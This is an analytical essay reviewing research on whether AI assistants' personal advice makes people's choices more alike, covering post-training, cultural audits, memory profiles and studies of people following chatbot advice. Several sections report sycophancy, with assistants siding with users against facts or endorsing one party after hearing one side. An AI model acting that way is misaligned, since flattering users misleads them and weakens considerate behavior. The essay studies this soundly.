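Most of the rise under GPT-5.4-nano came during training on example answers, before any training on ratings. This is evidence against the theory that raters' preference for comforting answers is the main cause, at least in Olmo. The theory could still hold for other assistants, because some of Olmo's comparisons came from an AI judge rather than from people. The first increase is also hard to interpret, because the model that had only learned to predict text received the posts in a different format from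 the others.

Whether Olmo's advice became less varied depends on which model judged it. The effective number of styles fell from 3.73 after text prediction to 2.33 at the end of training with GPT-5.4-nano as judge, but rose from 2.48 to 3.01 with Gemma and from 2.72 to 3.05 with Qwen. Gemma and Qwen classed most of the early model's replies as Enabler, so by their labels post-training replaced one dominant style with a somewhat more varied mix. The shift toward reassurance is well supported, but these results don't establish that training narrowed Olmo's range of advice styles.

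### Learning from human advice

The obvious remedy is to train a model on advice that people wrote. Kumar and colleagues tried this with 6,610 situations, training on the human reply alone, the reply preceded by a short plan, or the reply preceded by a reconstruction of what the adviser might have noticed. Measured with GPT-5.4-nano, the effective number of styles rose from 2.33 to between 4.08 and 4.40, which matched or exceeded the human figure of 4.08.

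But the replies were bad. When the human comment was a constructive challenge, 57% to 68% of the imitations were Doomer replies. The researchers then had each of 178 American adults who said they had experience giving advice rank six anonymous replies to each of four situations, first by what the person asking would want now and then by what would help more in the longer term. Raters placed each imitation model above the original Olmo in only 23% to 25% of the first rankings and 25% to 26% of the second. They also thought the imitations were less honest and more likely to do harm. The researchers had predicted the opposite when they registered the study.

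In one example, a man takes fatty food away from his wife because she had her gallbladder removed and gets ill when she eats too much fat. The original model missed the problem with his behavior and called his concern "commendable". A model trained on human replies answered, in full, "YTA. You need to work on your attitude", using the forum's abbreviation for "you're the asshole", but didn't suggest what he could do differently.

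Olmo could challenge people constructively but seldom did. In situations where the human reply had been challenging, at least one of Olmo's six attempts contained a constructive challenge only 7.9% of the time. Hints based on the human reply raised this to about 22%. A simple classifier that read the model's internal state before it replied could pick the suitable style out of three 65% of the time, while Olmo's replies used that style 31% of the time. However, a similar classifier using only the model's initial encoding of the words was right 60% of the time, which means much of the information was easy to get from the post's wording.

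The more successful fix combined people's approach to a problem with the model's own wording. For each situation, Olmo wrote three ordinary replies and three guided by a reconstruction of how the human adviser understood the problem. An AI judge picked the reply closest in style to the human one, and the researchers trained Olmo on 1,825 of the chosen replies. They then used reinforcement learning to improve quality, with a judge that had no access to the human reply and scored tone, understanding, honesty, likely harm and unnecessary length. The finished model takes only the person's post as input.

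In situations where an AI judge rated pushback as central to good advice, the share of replies that pushed back without contempt rose from 13.5% to 51.0%. Where pushback seemed unnecessary, the share rose from 2.0% to 6.4%. The man with the ill wife was now told that removing her food "can easily cross into overstepping" and that he should support her without controlling her.

A new group of 159 raters ranked this model above the original 49.5% of the time when judging what the person would want now, and 56.3% of the time when judging what would help in the longer term. The gap of 6.8 percentage points gives some support to the suspicion about ratings, because the same replies looked better when raters thought further ahead. Developers who collected only the immediate preference would have seen no reason to adopt the new model. But the raters were guessing about strangers' futures, and nobody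 checked how the advice turned out.

The raters also judged the repaired model's advice more likely to do harm, by 0.21 points on a seven-point scale, whereas the AI judges had scored it as less harmful. One of those judges had supplied the training scores. I think this is the most worrying result in the study, because developers increasingly use AI judges to train assistants, and here the judges were wrong about whether the repair made the advice more or less harmful.

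### When variety and quality conflict

Some of the variety in human advice comes from bad advice. GPT-5.4-nano classified 41% of the top human comments on the 1,280 situations as Enabler or Doomer replies. Excluding those two styles for everyone reduces the effective number of styles in the human comments from 3.87 to about 1.9, compared with 1.0 to 1.2 for the three assistants. With Gemma as the classifier, the figures are 2.9 for the human comments and 1.6 to 2.2 for the assistants. People still use a wider range of constructive styles, but the difference is much smaller than when all styles are counted.

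Some of the variety in human advice is dangerous. Gemma flagged 64 posts whose writers might be at risk of harm. It judged that the human replies recognized the risk in 45% of those posts, the original Olmo's replies in 77%, and replies from the models trained on human text in 31% to 39%. For those 64 people, an assistant that always answers with the same careful concern would probably have been safer than a random stranger.

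The conflict also arises outside advice. In the study by Karouzos and colleagues, judges preferred the post-trained models' stories to the original model's more than 97% of the time, although the effective number of different stories had fallen by 63%. A version of Olmo trained without example answers or comparisons kept 93% of its variety but solved only 50% to 61% of a set of school mathematics problems, compared with 80% and 93% for the other versions. In mathematics, researchers can work out how much of the lost variety was error, but they can't do that for advice about the sister-in-law because there is no answer key.

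### Three ways to build in variety

To restore variety without restoring bad advice, developers need some idea of which kinds of variety they want. Sorensen and colleagues describe three forms of pluralistic alignment, the attempt to make AI systems serve people with different values.

Overton pluralism means giving every reasonable answer in one reply. The name comes from the Overton window, the range of opinions a society finds acceptable. The woman would hear all four responses to the insult, with the case for each. Sorensen and colleagues say this approach suits advice because a list encourages people to deliberate. They also warn that someone must decide what counts as reasonable, and that a careless list gives weak options the same standing as strong ones.

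An earlier system produced such lists by combining a general model with several models trained on particular communities, then using another model to merge the results. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) instead trains a single small model to offer several defensible views. Either way, the list adds little variety to what people do if most of them try only the first suggestion.

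Steerable pluralism means answering faithfully from a perspective that someone specifies. If the woman explains that elders settle quarrels in her family, the assistant would suggest which aunt to approach and how. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) counts personalization as this kind of steering. Such steering could preserve differences between groups, but it could also make each group more uniform, as in the two towns whose residents all followed local custom.

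It is hard to tell from a model's decisions alone whether steering has worked. *Whose Alignment?* (2026) tested models on decisions made according to different organizations' policies. In one domain, models reached similarly accurate decisions even though they differed greatly in how well they followed the intended reasoning. An assistant might likewise recommend the aunt because the request contained the word "elders", and then wrongly recommend her when she was the one who had given offense.

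Distributional pluralism means giving each answer as often as a chosen population would. Of every hundred women who asked about the insult, the AI would tell about 40 to let it pass and 10 to ask a relative. This is the only form that directly preserves the population's mix of advice, but it's also the strangest to receive, since each woman's advice depends on chance. As Sorensen and colleagues note, it would pass on harmful opinions in proportion to their popularity, and a product with users everywhere has no obvious population to copy.

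Current assistants can't choose evenly among options well. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) reports that when models had to do this, more than 94% of calls returned the same option. In some cases the top option led the next by more than 14 on the logarithmic scale that models use for probabilities, making it over a million times as likely. Doubling the temperature cuts a lead of 14 to 7, which still leaves the top option about 1,100 times as likely. This helps explain why more randomness added so little variety to the names in Kirsten and colleagues' experiment.

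As that paper's title suggests, one way around the problem is to have the model describe the spread of answers instead of drawing from it. Zhang and colleagues do this by asking for answers together with their probabilities. The probabilities may not be essential, since *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found that asking for many answers at once worked about as well. Like follow-up questions, either method widens the range of answers only for the person using it, unless developers build it into the product.

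### Developers' rules on influencing many people

Anthropic's constitution, published in January 2026, describes how the company wants Claude to behave. It lists scale and correlation among the ways Claude differs from a human professional. Claude talks with a huge number of people, and every copy of a model has the same weights, so its mistakes repeat and compound. Anthropic also asks Claude to be wary of flattening the world's diversity.

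OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec. Its late-2025 version ruled out using models to undermine human autonomy or manipulate people on a large scale, and told the assistant not to steer users toward an agenda of its own. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* for the August 18, 2026 update mostly list changes unrelated to personal advice, such as those on relationships with teenagers. One relevant change clarifies how assistants should handle false or unsupported premises, which people usually include when they describe a family quarrel.

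Banning an assistant from pushing an agenda does little to make its advice less uniform, because it could recommend a private talk to everyone without having an agenda. Each reply could still be honest, considerate and right for the person who reads it. Anthropic's point about correlation is more relevant, but Claude sees one conversation at a time, so only the company can count how many people got the same advice.

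## How advice changes with the person asking

In most of the experiments so far, researchers gave a model a problem and little else, but real users supply more context. The woman with the rude sister-in-law might mention that she lives in Lagos, or write in Korean. Her assistant may have stored notes from earlier conversations, including one in which she called her husband's family snobs. She will also probably tell the story in her favor.

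An AI model could give people different advice by adjusting to each person in three ways. It can respond to the person's background, either stated or suggested by their language. It can use what the product has stored about them. It can also agree with them because they seem to want agreement, which is called sycophancy. If these adjustments were large enough, a few assistants could advise a billion people and leave them as different from one another as before.

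### Ten dilemmas in ten countries

In an April 2026 audit, *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?*, Jeripity Venkata put ten personal dilemmas to Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash on behalf of imaginary users from ten countries. In one, the user's family has begun planning a wedding to someone the user feels nothing for. In another, an eldest child has a job offer abroad and aging parents who need support at home.

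For nine of the countries, the models received every dilemma in three forms: in the local language with no country named, in the local language with a sentence such as "I am from India", and in English with that sentence. The American version came only in English, with no country named. This produced 840 replies.

Two other language models rated each reply from 1 (strongly collectivist) to 5 (strongly individualist), with 3 as balanced. Jeripity Venkata averaged the two ratings and subtracted a score for the country, based on its people's answers to the World Values Survey, an international survey of what people believe and want. A positive gap means the advice was more individualist than the country's people appear to be.

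The gap between the models' advice and the survey scores averaged +0.76. It was +1.85 for Nigeria and +0.82 for India, and only Japan's was negative, at −0.43. GPT-5.4 and Claude averaged almost the same (+0.92 and +0.89), while Gemini averaged about half that. Compared with the survey scores, the models were most individualist about a wife's career and an arranged marriage, and slightly too deferential about whether to challenge a manager.

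| | Survey score | Advice: local language, no country named | Advice: local language, country named | Advice: English, country named |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nigeria | 1.94 | 4.17 | 3.77 | 3.78 |
| India | 2.08 | 3.15 | 2.93 | 3.05 |
| China | 2.55 | 3.95 | 3.50 | 3.50 |
| Russia | 2.73 | 4.02 | 4.00 | 3.85 |
| Brazil | 2.98 | 4.10 | 4.27 | 4.02 |
| Mexico | 3.32 | 4.05 | 3.52 | 3.50 |
| South Korea | 3.33 | 3.98 | 3.87 | 3.77 |
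| Germany | 3.38 | 4.10 | 4.15 | 4.40 |
| Japan | 4.07 | 3.90 | 3.63 | 3.50 |
| Standard deviation | 0.68 | 0.31 | 0.40 | 0.38 |

The advice became more collectivist for most countries when the user named the country. With the language held constant, the average rating fell from 3.94 to 3.74, where a lower rating means more collectivist advice, and the drop was about half a point for Mexico and China. Once the user had named a country, switching from English to the local language hardly changed the average, partly because it made Claude's advice more collectivist and Gemini's more individualist, by 0.14 points each. The change in GPT-5.4's advice was small enough to be due to chance.

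The Nigerian row is a useful check on the ratings. Its "local language" is English, so the last two columns come from the same request sent twice, and they differ by only 0.01. The Nigerian request that names no country is also worded the same as the American one, and the two scored 4.17 and 4.23.

### Whether the lean narrows anything

People often treat an individualist lean in AI advice as evidence that it makes people more alike. USC Dornsife's *AI is changing more than your writing* describes an opinion piece in which the psychologist Yalda Daryani and colleagues warn that AI assistants are making cultures more alike. Daryani says that someone who asks for advice gets "the perspective of a very specific group of people".

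Even if that is true, the differences between countries could remain, because a lean shifts the advice in every country by the same amount. Those differences would narrow only if advice varied less from country to country than people's values do.

The gaps in the audit do look like narrowing, since the largest is in the most collectivist country and the only negative one is in the most individualist. In the last row of the table, the survey scores have a standard deviation of 0.68 across the nine countries, compared with 0.31 for the advice when users name no country and about 0.4 when they do. At face value, advice varies a little over half as much as values do, even when users say where they are from.

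When people don't mention their country, the advice is nearly the same everywhere except India. The other eight countries' individualism scores all fall between 3.90 and 4.17, with a standard deviation of 0.09. A Mexican and a Russian who each write in their own language without mentioning their country can expect about equally individualist advice.

The survey half of this comparison is unreliable. Jeripity Venkata says the survey scores run between the lowest and highest possible answers to each question. But on one question Nigeria scores exactly 1.00 and Japan exactly 5.00, which would mean that every Nigerian in the survey gave one extreme answer and every Japanese person gave the other. Much more likely, the calculation stretched the scores so that the most extreme countries set the ends of the scale. This would exaggerate how much values differ between countries and make the advice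 look more uniform than it is.

A worse problem is that four of the five numbers the audit uses to identify its survey questions belong to questions on other topics in the World Values Survey questionnaire.

| Question | Topic according to the audit | What the survey asks | Dilemmas scored against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q6 | Religion | How important religion is in your life | Therapy and family shame; religious event or career |
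| Q31 | Obedience | Whether men make better business executives | Eldest child abroad; reporting a relative |
| Q45 | Divorce | Whether greater respect for authority would be good | Arranged marriage; unhappy marriage |
| Q71 | Authority | Confidence in the government | Career or parents; challenging a manager; questioning a doctor |
| Q75 | Gender roles | Confidence in universities | A wife's career |

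The survey's data files use the same numbering. IHSN's *World Values Survey* (2023), a catalog entry for the German data, lists Q75 as confidence in universities, and IHSN's *World Values Survey* (2024), an entry for the American data, lists Q31 as the question about executives. If the audit used the questions it lists, it compared advice on eight of the ten dilemmas with answers on a different subject. The judgment that advice about a wife's career is "too individualist for India" may reflect only that Indians trust their universities.

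So the gaps for particular countries, including Japan's reversal, are not very reliable, and neither is the pattern that looked like narrowing. When the advice is roughly constant, subtracting almost any country score from it gives the largest gap where that score is lowest, even if the score measures the wrong thing.

This problem doesn't affect the ratings of the advice, which don't depend on the survey, but the ratings have other weaknesses. The two judges agreed only moderately, with a correlation of 0.58, and both may share the leanings of the models they rated. They also had access to each user's country. The study used only ten dilemmas and relied on Google Translate for translations. Still, the replies averaged about 3.8 on a scale where 3 is balanced, and only the Indian ones came near 3. Models from three competing companies seem to lean toward individualist advice, but we need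 other data to tell whether this narrows the differences between countries.

### Everyday norms in ninety societies

The two spreads can be measured much better for norms, meaning how acceptable people find a given behavior, because models and people have answered the same questions on the same scale. Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling (2026), in *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms*, used a survey in which more than 25,000 people in 90 societies rated 150 scenarios. Each scenario placed one of 15 behaviors, such as laughing or flirting, in one of 10 situations. The researchers asked GPT-5, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro to estimate each society's average rating.

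For the average scenario, the models' estimates varied between societies only 43% to 49% as much as the real ratings did, or 47% to 54% after correcting for noise in the survey. Within a society, the models' ratings varied more across scenarios than people's did, so the models understated differences between societies in particular rather than variation in general.

They were also poor at telling which societies were stricter about which behaviors. The correlation between estimated and real ratings across societies averaged only 0.23 to 0.33. It was higher for kissing and flirting, which people write about as matters of culture, and low for ordinary behavior like talking or reading a newspaper. Most advice about relatives concerns conduct closer to this ordinary behavior.

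In a test with 16 societies, using the survey's own languages removed between 22% and 69% of the shortfall in variation, depending on the model, though the extra variation wasn't always accurate. Algerians and Saudis answered the same Arabic questionnaire and differed in their norms, but none of the four models reproduced that difference in either English or Arabic.

Eriksson and colleagues also asked the models for ratings without naming a society. In three of the four models, the answers were closest to the same model's ratings for the United States, and in the fourth the United States came second. But the answers weren't especially close to what Americans had said in the survey. When the 90 societies were ranked by how closely their survey responses matched the answers, the United States came between 4th and 24th. A user who doesn't say where she lives may get norms that are closer to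 the model's ratings for the United States than to Americans' own.

These estimates of norms weren't given in response to requests for advice, and most of the survey's participants were students. But an assistant can fit its advice to local custom only as far as its model has learned that custom. If people in 90 societies followed advice based on these estimates, the standard deviation of what they find acceptable would fall by about half. The evidence that shared advice would make societies more alike is therefore reasonably good, though indirect.

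Some models may exaggerate national differences when told a user's nationality. Luther and Brown (2025), in *The American Ghost in the Machine*, gave eight models a standard questionnaire on cultural values. With no country named, five gave answers closest to American values. Naming one of six countries brought seven of the eight closer to the named country's values overall, but GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 appeared to overshoot. When told to answer as French people, all eight gave answers closer to American values than to French ones.

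A developer's nationality doesn't seem to help much either. Luther and Brown (2025), in *DeepSeek's WEIRD Behavior*, found that two models from the Chinese company DeepSeek stayed closer to the United States than to China, no matter which language the researchers used or which of the two countries they named. GPT-4.1, an American model, came close to China when they asked in Chinese.

Telling a model which country a person is from does not make its answers vary among people from that country. *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas* (2026) reports that models role-playing people from a given country fell short of its average position and gave answers much more concentrated than those of its real residents. A Nigerian who wants to break with family custom and one who wants to keep it would both get advice based on the same picture of Nigeria.

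### The same question in another language or from another person

Ratings of individualism provide little guidance on what a person should do next. In *Personas Differ from Native-Language Generation*, Won and Hu (August 2026) addressed that more directly by asking eight models to choose actions. They took 600 questions about colleagues, friends, partners and family from an English-language advice forum and translated them into 12 languages. For each question, the models picked one of three responses: confronting the problem, pulling back from the other person, or redirecting, which covers compromise, mediation and other less direct approaches.

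| | Confront | Pull back | Redirect |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 34.1% | 13.9% | 52.0% |
| Question and answer in another language | 28.8% | 13.5% | 57.6% |
| English, with the model told it is a native speaker of another language | 32.3% | 14.3% | 53.4% |

Language made a modest difference. Using a language other than English changed at least 6% of the recommendations, and possibly many more, since changes in opposite directions cancel out in the totals. Telling a model to play a native speaker had a smaller effect. That instruction gave the model an identity and left the user's unstated, whereas in Jeripity Venkata's audit the user said where she was from.

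One forum user asked about a boyfriend who always answers complaints with "I didn't mean to". GPT-5.5's Korean answer suggested telling him that she hoped he wouldn't hear her feedback as an attack. When it played a Korean speaker in English, it suggested telling him that if he couldn't listen, "we're not solving anything". Two Koreans with the same problem could therefore have quite different conversations depending on how a product handles their language.

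The difference could preserve some variety between language communities, but nobody knows whether it matches the real differences between them. Won and Hu didn't ask any native speakers what they would do. Every question also began as an English speaker's problem, so the study leaves out any variety that comes from people in different places having different quarrels.

What users say about themselves can change an answer far more than the language does. The clearest demonstration comes from health advice, where facts can be counted. In *Same Question, Different Answers*, an audit published in October 2026, Yousefi, Aiersilan and colleagues asked six models the same four questions about quitting smoking. They preceded each question with a sentence or so of self-description from one of 12 invented people, who were aged 16 to 68 and ranged from complete novices to medical experts.

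Every model named prescription medicines less often to 16-year-olds than to the older people, by 32 to 67 percentage points. GPT-5.5 named them in 22% of its replies to 16-year-olds and 88% of its replies to the 40- and 68-year-olds. Some of this caution is appropriate because regulators haven't approved these drugs for minors. But a reply could still name a drug and explain why it isn't recommended.

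Five of the six models gave fewer basic facts to people who claimed to know the subject. Claude Sonnet gave novices an average of 4.2 of the seven facts and experts 2.7. When a lung doctor who smoked in secret asked how to quit, one of its replies focused on the shame that health workers feel about smoking and included only two of the seven facts. The invented people also differed in occupation and smoking history, so Yousefi and colleagues don't attribute these gaps to age or expertise alone.

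This variety is between groups. Teenagers as a group got different replies than adults did, but two teenagers with the same background could expect much the same reply. A short set of instructions telling the models to give everyone the same core facts cut the gap between teenagers and adults by 25 to 62 points. Anyone who deploys an assistant can remove much of this kind of variety with a few sentences, and in medicine there are good reasons to do so.

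### What the assistant remembers

Many assistants now have a memory feature that condenses earlier conversations into a short profile, so people don't have to describe themselves every time. The product places the profile, or parts of old conversations, in front of the new question. Everyone still uses the same model, but it starts from different text for each person. Google's Gemini can also use a person's search history, and Meta's assistant also uses their activity on Facebook and Instagram.

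Memory should make advice more varied, because a model can take each person's history into account. A model with a record of the sister-in-law's last three insults could reasonably recommend something firmer than a private talk. But researchers have mostly measured whether memory makes models agree with users more.

AI advice usually changes with the person asking. In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2025) had 38 American college students use a chatbot for two weeks, averaging 90 queries each. They then gave several models personal dilemmas from Reddit, with and without each student's history. A memory profile raised the tendency to side with the person asking by 45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 16% for GPT-4.1 Mini. It made no significant difference for GPT-5.1 or Llama 4 Scout.

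Researchers at Meta found the same tendency on a larger scale with invented users. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin et al., 2026) counts agreement only when the model should have corrected or qualified the user's claim. Placing a one-paragraph profile of the user directly before the question raised the rate of such agreement by an average of 7 percentage points across 14 models. The increases ranged from 0.3 points for Claude Opus 4.6 to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. Another user's profile had little effect, so the models were responding to whether the profile fit the question.

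However, part of the change appears regardless of who the user is. Jain and colleagues found that Llama 4 Scout and Gemini 2.5 Pro became more agreeable even after synthetic conversations that had nothing to do with the user. Bhattacharjee and colleagues saw a smaller rise when the earlier conversation belonged to a different invented person. Memory can apparently make an assistant friendlier to everyone without tailoring its responses much to each person. Neither group measured how much two people's advice on the same problem diverged, which would show whether memory preserves variety.

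### Agreement as a source of variety

Sycophancy works against homogenization because an assistant that endorses whatever each person was already inclined to do preserves the differences between them. It might support one person in answering back and another in keeping quiet, if that is what each already wanted to do. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) reports an experiment in which people's choices converged less when the chatbot was more sycophantic.

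Estimates of how much echoing occurs depend on who measures it and how. Anthropic used an automated grader that looked at whether Claude pushed back, kept its position when challenged, praised ideas only as much as they deserved and spoke frankly. The grader flagged sycophancy in 9% of the guidance conversations, but in 25% of those about relationships. In some of these, Claude agreed outright that the other person was in the wrong after hearing only one side. In others, it helped people read romantic interest into ordinary friendliness.

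People push back on Claude more about relationships than about anything else, in 21% of conversations against an average of 15% for other subjects. Claude was sycophantic in 18% of guidance conversations where people pushed back and 9% of those where they didn't. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found a similar pattern in how people word their questions. When given no user profile, the models agreed inappropriately with 34% of messages from users who seemed closed to disagreement and 14% of messages from those who seemed open to it. Sycophancy therefore does most to keep stubborn people different from others. Someone who is undecided gives the assistant little to agree with and is also the most likely to follow its advice.

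Models seem to give way to social pressure most easily on moral questions. According to *Right or Wrong, Models Comply* (2026), models under such pressure still distinguish good corrections from bad ones on factual questions, but lose that ability on moral ones. However, the models in *Beyond Sycophancy* (2026) accommodated opinions only within a certain distance of their own, and that distance varied by model. This would preserve moderate differences between users but pull users with unusual views toward the middle.

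The variety that sycophancy preserves isn't always good. If the woman and her sister-in-law each consult an assistant about the same dinner, each may hear that the other behaved badly. Their opinions then differ as much as before, but both women have changed in the same way by becoming more certain. In *What Did They Mean?* (2026), three models answered questions about ambiguous social situations, and only 9 of 72 replies left the ambiguity unresolved. The rest settled on an interpretation, often the narrator's. Experiments by Cheng and colleagues also suggest that sycophantic replies weaken people's intentions to behave considerately.

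Developers have good reasons to reduce sycophancy, and they are making progress. Claude Opus 4.7, which was trained on artificial relationship problems, was sycophantic about half as often as Opus 4.6 when giving relationship guidance. Anthropic tested this by having the new model continue real conversations in which earlier versions had already been sycophantic, which makes it hard to change course. Many other things also changed between the two models, so Anthropic doesn't attribute the whole improvement to the new training data.

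### What replaces the echo

Reducing sycophancy could make advice more uniform, and simple arithmetic shows how. Suppose an assistant backs the user's own inclination in a share *s* of conversations and gives its standard recommendation in the rest. The share of people who are advised to choose response *i* is then

$$p_i' = s\,p_i + (1-s)\,d_i$$

where $p_i$ is the share already inclined that way and $d_i$ is how often the assistant recommends it when it isn't echoing anyone.

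In the made-up quarrel, people's own inclinations have an effective number of 3.60. If the assistant echoes the inclinations of a quarter of these people (Anthropic's relationship figure, used here for illustration) and recommends a private talk to everyone else, the effective number of recommendations is 1.88. If developers halve the echoing, the effective number drops to 1.46, and 91% of people are advised to talk privately.

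This is close to the worst case, because it assumes that the standard recommendation never varies. If an assistant stopped echoing people and paid closer attention to their circumstances, its advice could become more varied. Anthropic gives an example in which someone asked whether their text messages were clingy. Claude Sonnet 4.6 changed its answer when the person objected. Opus 4.7 said that the messages weren't clingy, but pointed to anxious thoughts the person had described earlier. Someone who sent the same messages but hadn't described such thoughts would presumably have received different advice.

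Other attempts have gone worse. *ELEPHANT* (2025), a study of sycophancy in advice, found that when models were instructed to question how users framed their problems, some replies disputed a minor premise and missed the one that mattered. Human advisers had told women that their relationships were toxic, but the models encouraged the women to be more accepting of their boyfriends' behavior. Those replies no longer echoed the women, but took no better account of what the boyfriends had done.

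How much an assistant echoes its users depends partly on who rates its replies. Bhattacharjee and colleagues examined three sets of human comparisons between replies to test whether people reward agreement. Overall, raters preferred the more agreeable reply more often, but by only 1.5 to 10.6 percentage points. The results differed sharply between sets when users made mistaken moral or interpersonal claims. Visitors to a public site for comparing chatbots favored the more agreeable reply by 23.4 points, while annotators recruited from five countries to represent diverse values slightly favored the less agreeable one. Training on the annotators' preferences would probably produce an assistant that contradicts people more, and the variety of its advice would then depend on whether it contradicts them all in the same way.

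## Whether people act on the advice

The best evidence on whether people act on AI advice comes from a trial by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems. *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) studied 2,302 adults broadly representative of the UK population. Each person chose health, careers or relationships and answered 16 questions about it. Most then spent 20 minutes discussing an issue of their own in that area with GPT-4o. A randomly chosen control group, about a ninth of the total, talked with it about hobbies or interests instead. Two to three weeks later, the researchers asked everyone whether they had followed the chatbot's advice, and about 95% responded.

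The researchers also varied GPT-4o's instructions. Telling it to be specific, or to put safety first, made no reliable difference to how many people followed its advice. Giving it the person's details and questionnaire answers raised the rate by about four percentage points.

| | Reported following the advice |
|---|---|
| Control group (hobbies or interests) | 59.5% |
| Personal advice, all participants | 75.6% |
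| GPT-4o had the person's details | 77.7% |
| GPT-4o did not have them | 73.6% |
| Health | 73.0% |
| Relationships | 70.5% |
| Careers | 64.8% |
| Most severe problems | 62% |
| High-stakes advice | Over 60% |

The only statistically significant difference among health, career and relationship advice was between health and careers. All three rates are below the overall rate of 75.6%, so the researchers probably calculated them on a different set of participants.

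An AI grader rated the stakes of the main piece of advice in each conversation by how consequential it was, how hard it would be to undo and how long it would take. These ratings had no reliable link to whether people followed the advice. Severity, which combined people's own ratings of their problem with an AI grader's, mattered somewhat. People with moderately serious problems were the most likely to follow the advice and those with the most serious were the least likely, though most of them still did. Luettgau and colleagues worry that people don't rely on AI any less when the stakes are higher. They may be right, but most of the conversations were about fairly low-stakes matters, and the study didn't assign stakes at random.

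Younger people, religious believers and frequent chatbot users were more likely to report following the advice. Younger adults are also more likely to ask for it, so if the advice makes people behave more alike, the effect should be largest among them.

The advice did not make people feel better for long. Right after the conversation, people who had discussed a personal issue scored slightly lower on a combined measure of well-being than those who had talked about hobbies, and the two groups were level by the follow-up. People who followed the advice did improve more than people who didn't, but this was just as true of advice about hobbies. High uptake therefore does not show that the advice suited the people who took it.

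### What reported following can mean

People may misremember what they did, or give the answer they think researchers want. The control group's high rate is a reason for caution. Some of those people surely tried a new recipe or running route that GPT-4o suggested, but others may just tend to say yes. Subtracting their 59.5% from 75.6% doesn't isolate the effect of personal advice either, because the two groups received advice about different things.

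A more serious problem is that people who follow advice might have done the same thing anyway. Someone who already plans to see a doctor about a bad knee might mention it to GPT-4o, be told to see one, and go. She can truthfully report that she followed the advice, even though it changed nothing. To measure this, researchers could have everyone describe a problem, generate advice for all of them, show it to a random half of them, and later check how many in each half had done what it recommended. The trial had no such comparison. People who found the advice surprising were somewhat more likely to follow it, which suggests that not everyone who followed the advice had already planned to do what it recommended.

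In the made-up quarrel, 30% of people would talk privately to the sister-in-law without any advice. Suppose everyone asks an assistant, it recommends a private talk to all of them, and 75.6% have one. The advice has then changed what about 46% of people do, and the effective number of responses falls from 3.60 to 2.20, assuming everyone else divides among the other responses in the same proportions as before. If only one person in ten asks, it falls to 3.56. But if 70% would have talked privately anyway and 75.6% do so after everyone gets the advice, it has changed what only about 6% do.

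People who answer yes to the follow-up question may also have done very different things. Of two people who followed advice to "communicate more openly", one might have sent a text message and the other might have booked a weekend away. Even if 75 percent of people follow vague advice, the population's behavior could stay nearly as varied as it was before.

### When an assistant sides with everyone

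*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 2,405 Americans. The results suggest that sycophancy can affect how people act, even though it only endorses what they already think.

In two of the experiments, participants imagined being the person in a conflict from r/AmItheAsshole. The forum had judged that person to be in the wrong, but GPT-4o had not. Each participant read a reply that either supported or criticized what the person had done. In the third experiment, people recalled a real conflict from their own lives, such as one about excluding someone, and discussed it with an AI over eight rounds. Participants in all three experiments then rated how right they had been. They also rated whether they should apologize, do something to make things better, or change something about themselves, and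 these three ratings together measured their willingness to repair the relationship.

| Experiment | Participants | Belief in being right, supportive vs critical AI | Willingness to repair, supportive vs critical AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, varying how human the reply sounded | 804 | 62% higher | 28% lower |
| Imagined conflict, varying whether the reply was labeled human or AI | 801 | 43% higher | 21% lower |
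| Real conflict, live conversation | 800 | 25% higher | 10% lower |

The effect was smallest for real conflicts, where people knew the whole story and had probably made up their minds long before. In these conflicts, the two groups differed by about one point on a seven-point scale in how right they felt, and by about half a point in how willing they were to repair the relationship. In messages to the other person, 75% of participants who had received criticism apologized or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received support.

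The study compared supportive advice with critical advice, though, not with neutral advice or no advice. For the live conversations, Cheng and colleagues (2025 preprint) instructed one version of GPT-4o to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" and the other to treat them as unreasonable, unjustified and unacceptable. The difference could therefore arise because support made people less willing to apologize, criticism made them more willing, or both. Cheng and colleagues assume the first when they use "decreases" in the paper's title. They acknowledge that they had no neutral condition, and explain that people often took "neutral" replies as agreement. The supportive version was the more realistic of the two, because it endorsed users' actions about as often as leading commercial models did at the time.

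If support does reduce apologies, assistants that agree with everyone can make people behave more alike. If an assistant told the woman and her sister-in-law each that she was right, both would become less likely to apologize. The supportive replies in the experiments were also less likely to mention the other person or consider that person's point of view, whichever side of the conflict the participant was on.

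This common shift doesn't have to reduce variety. If the only two options are apologizing and not apologizing, the effective number is 1.75 for the group that received criticism and 2.00 for the group that received support. The supported group was more varied because support brought the split closer to even. If support had reduced the share who apologized to 10%, the effective number would have been 1.38. Support could therefore make people less alike where most of them would otherwise apologize, and have the opposite effect where few would.

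### How long the influence lasts

Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl first tested ChatGPT's influence on moral judgments within weeks of its release. In *ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment* (2023), they asked it whether to sacrifice one person to save five, and it argued sometimes for and sometimes against. They then showed people one of its answers and asked whether it was right to push a stranger off a bridge to stop a runaway trolley from killing five. According to a follow-up paper, *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (2025), 63% of those who knew the advice came from ChatGPT approved of pushing when the advice favored the sacrifice, and 25% when it opposed it. Across the whole experiment, 80% of participants thought they would have made the same judgment without advice.

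ChatGPT's inconsistency, which Krügel and colleagues saw as a danger, would have helped to preserve variety in people's judgments. If half of users had received the argument for pushing the stranger and half the argument against, about 44% would have approved of pushing him, which is close to an even split. If all of them had received the argument against, only 25% would have approved. Newer models give much the same verdict when asked the same question repeatedly, so they are more likely to push people in one direction.

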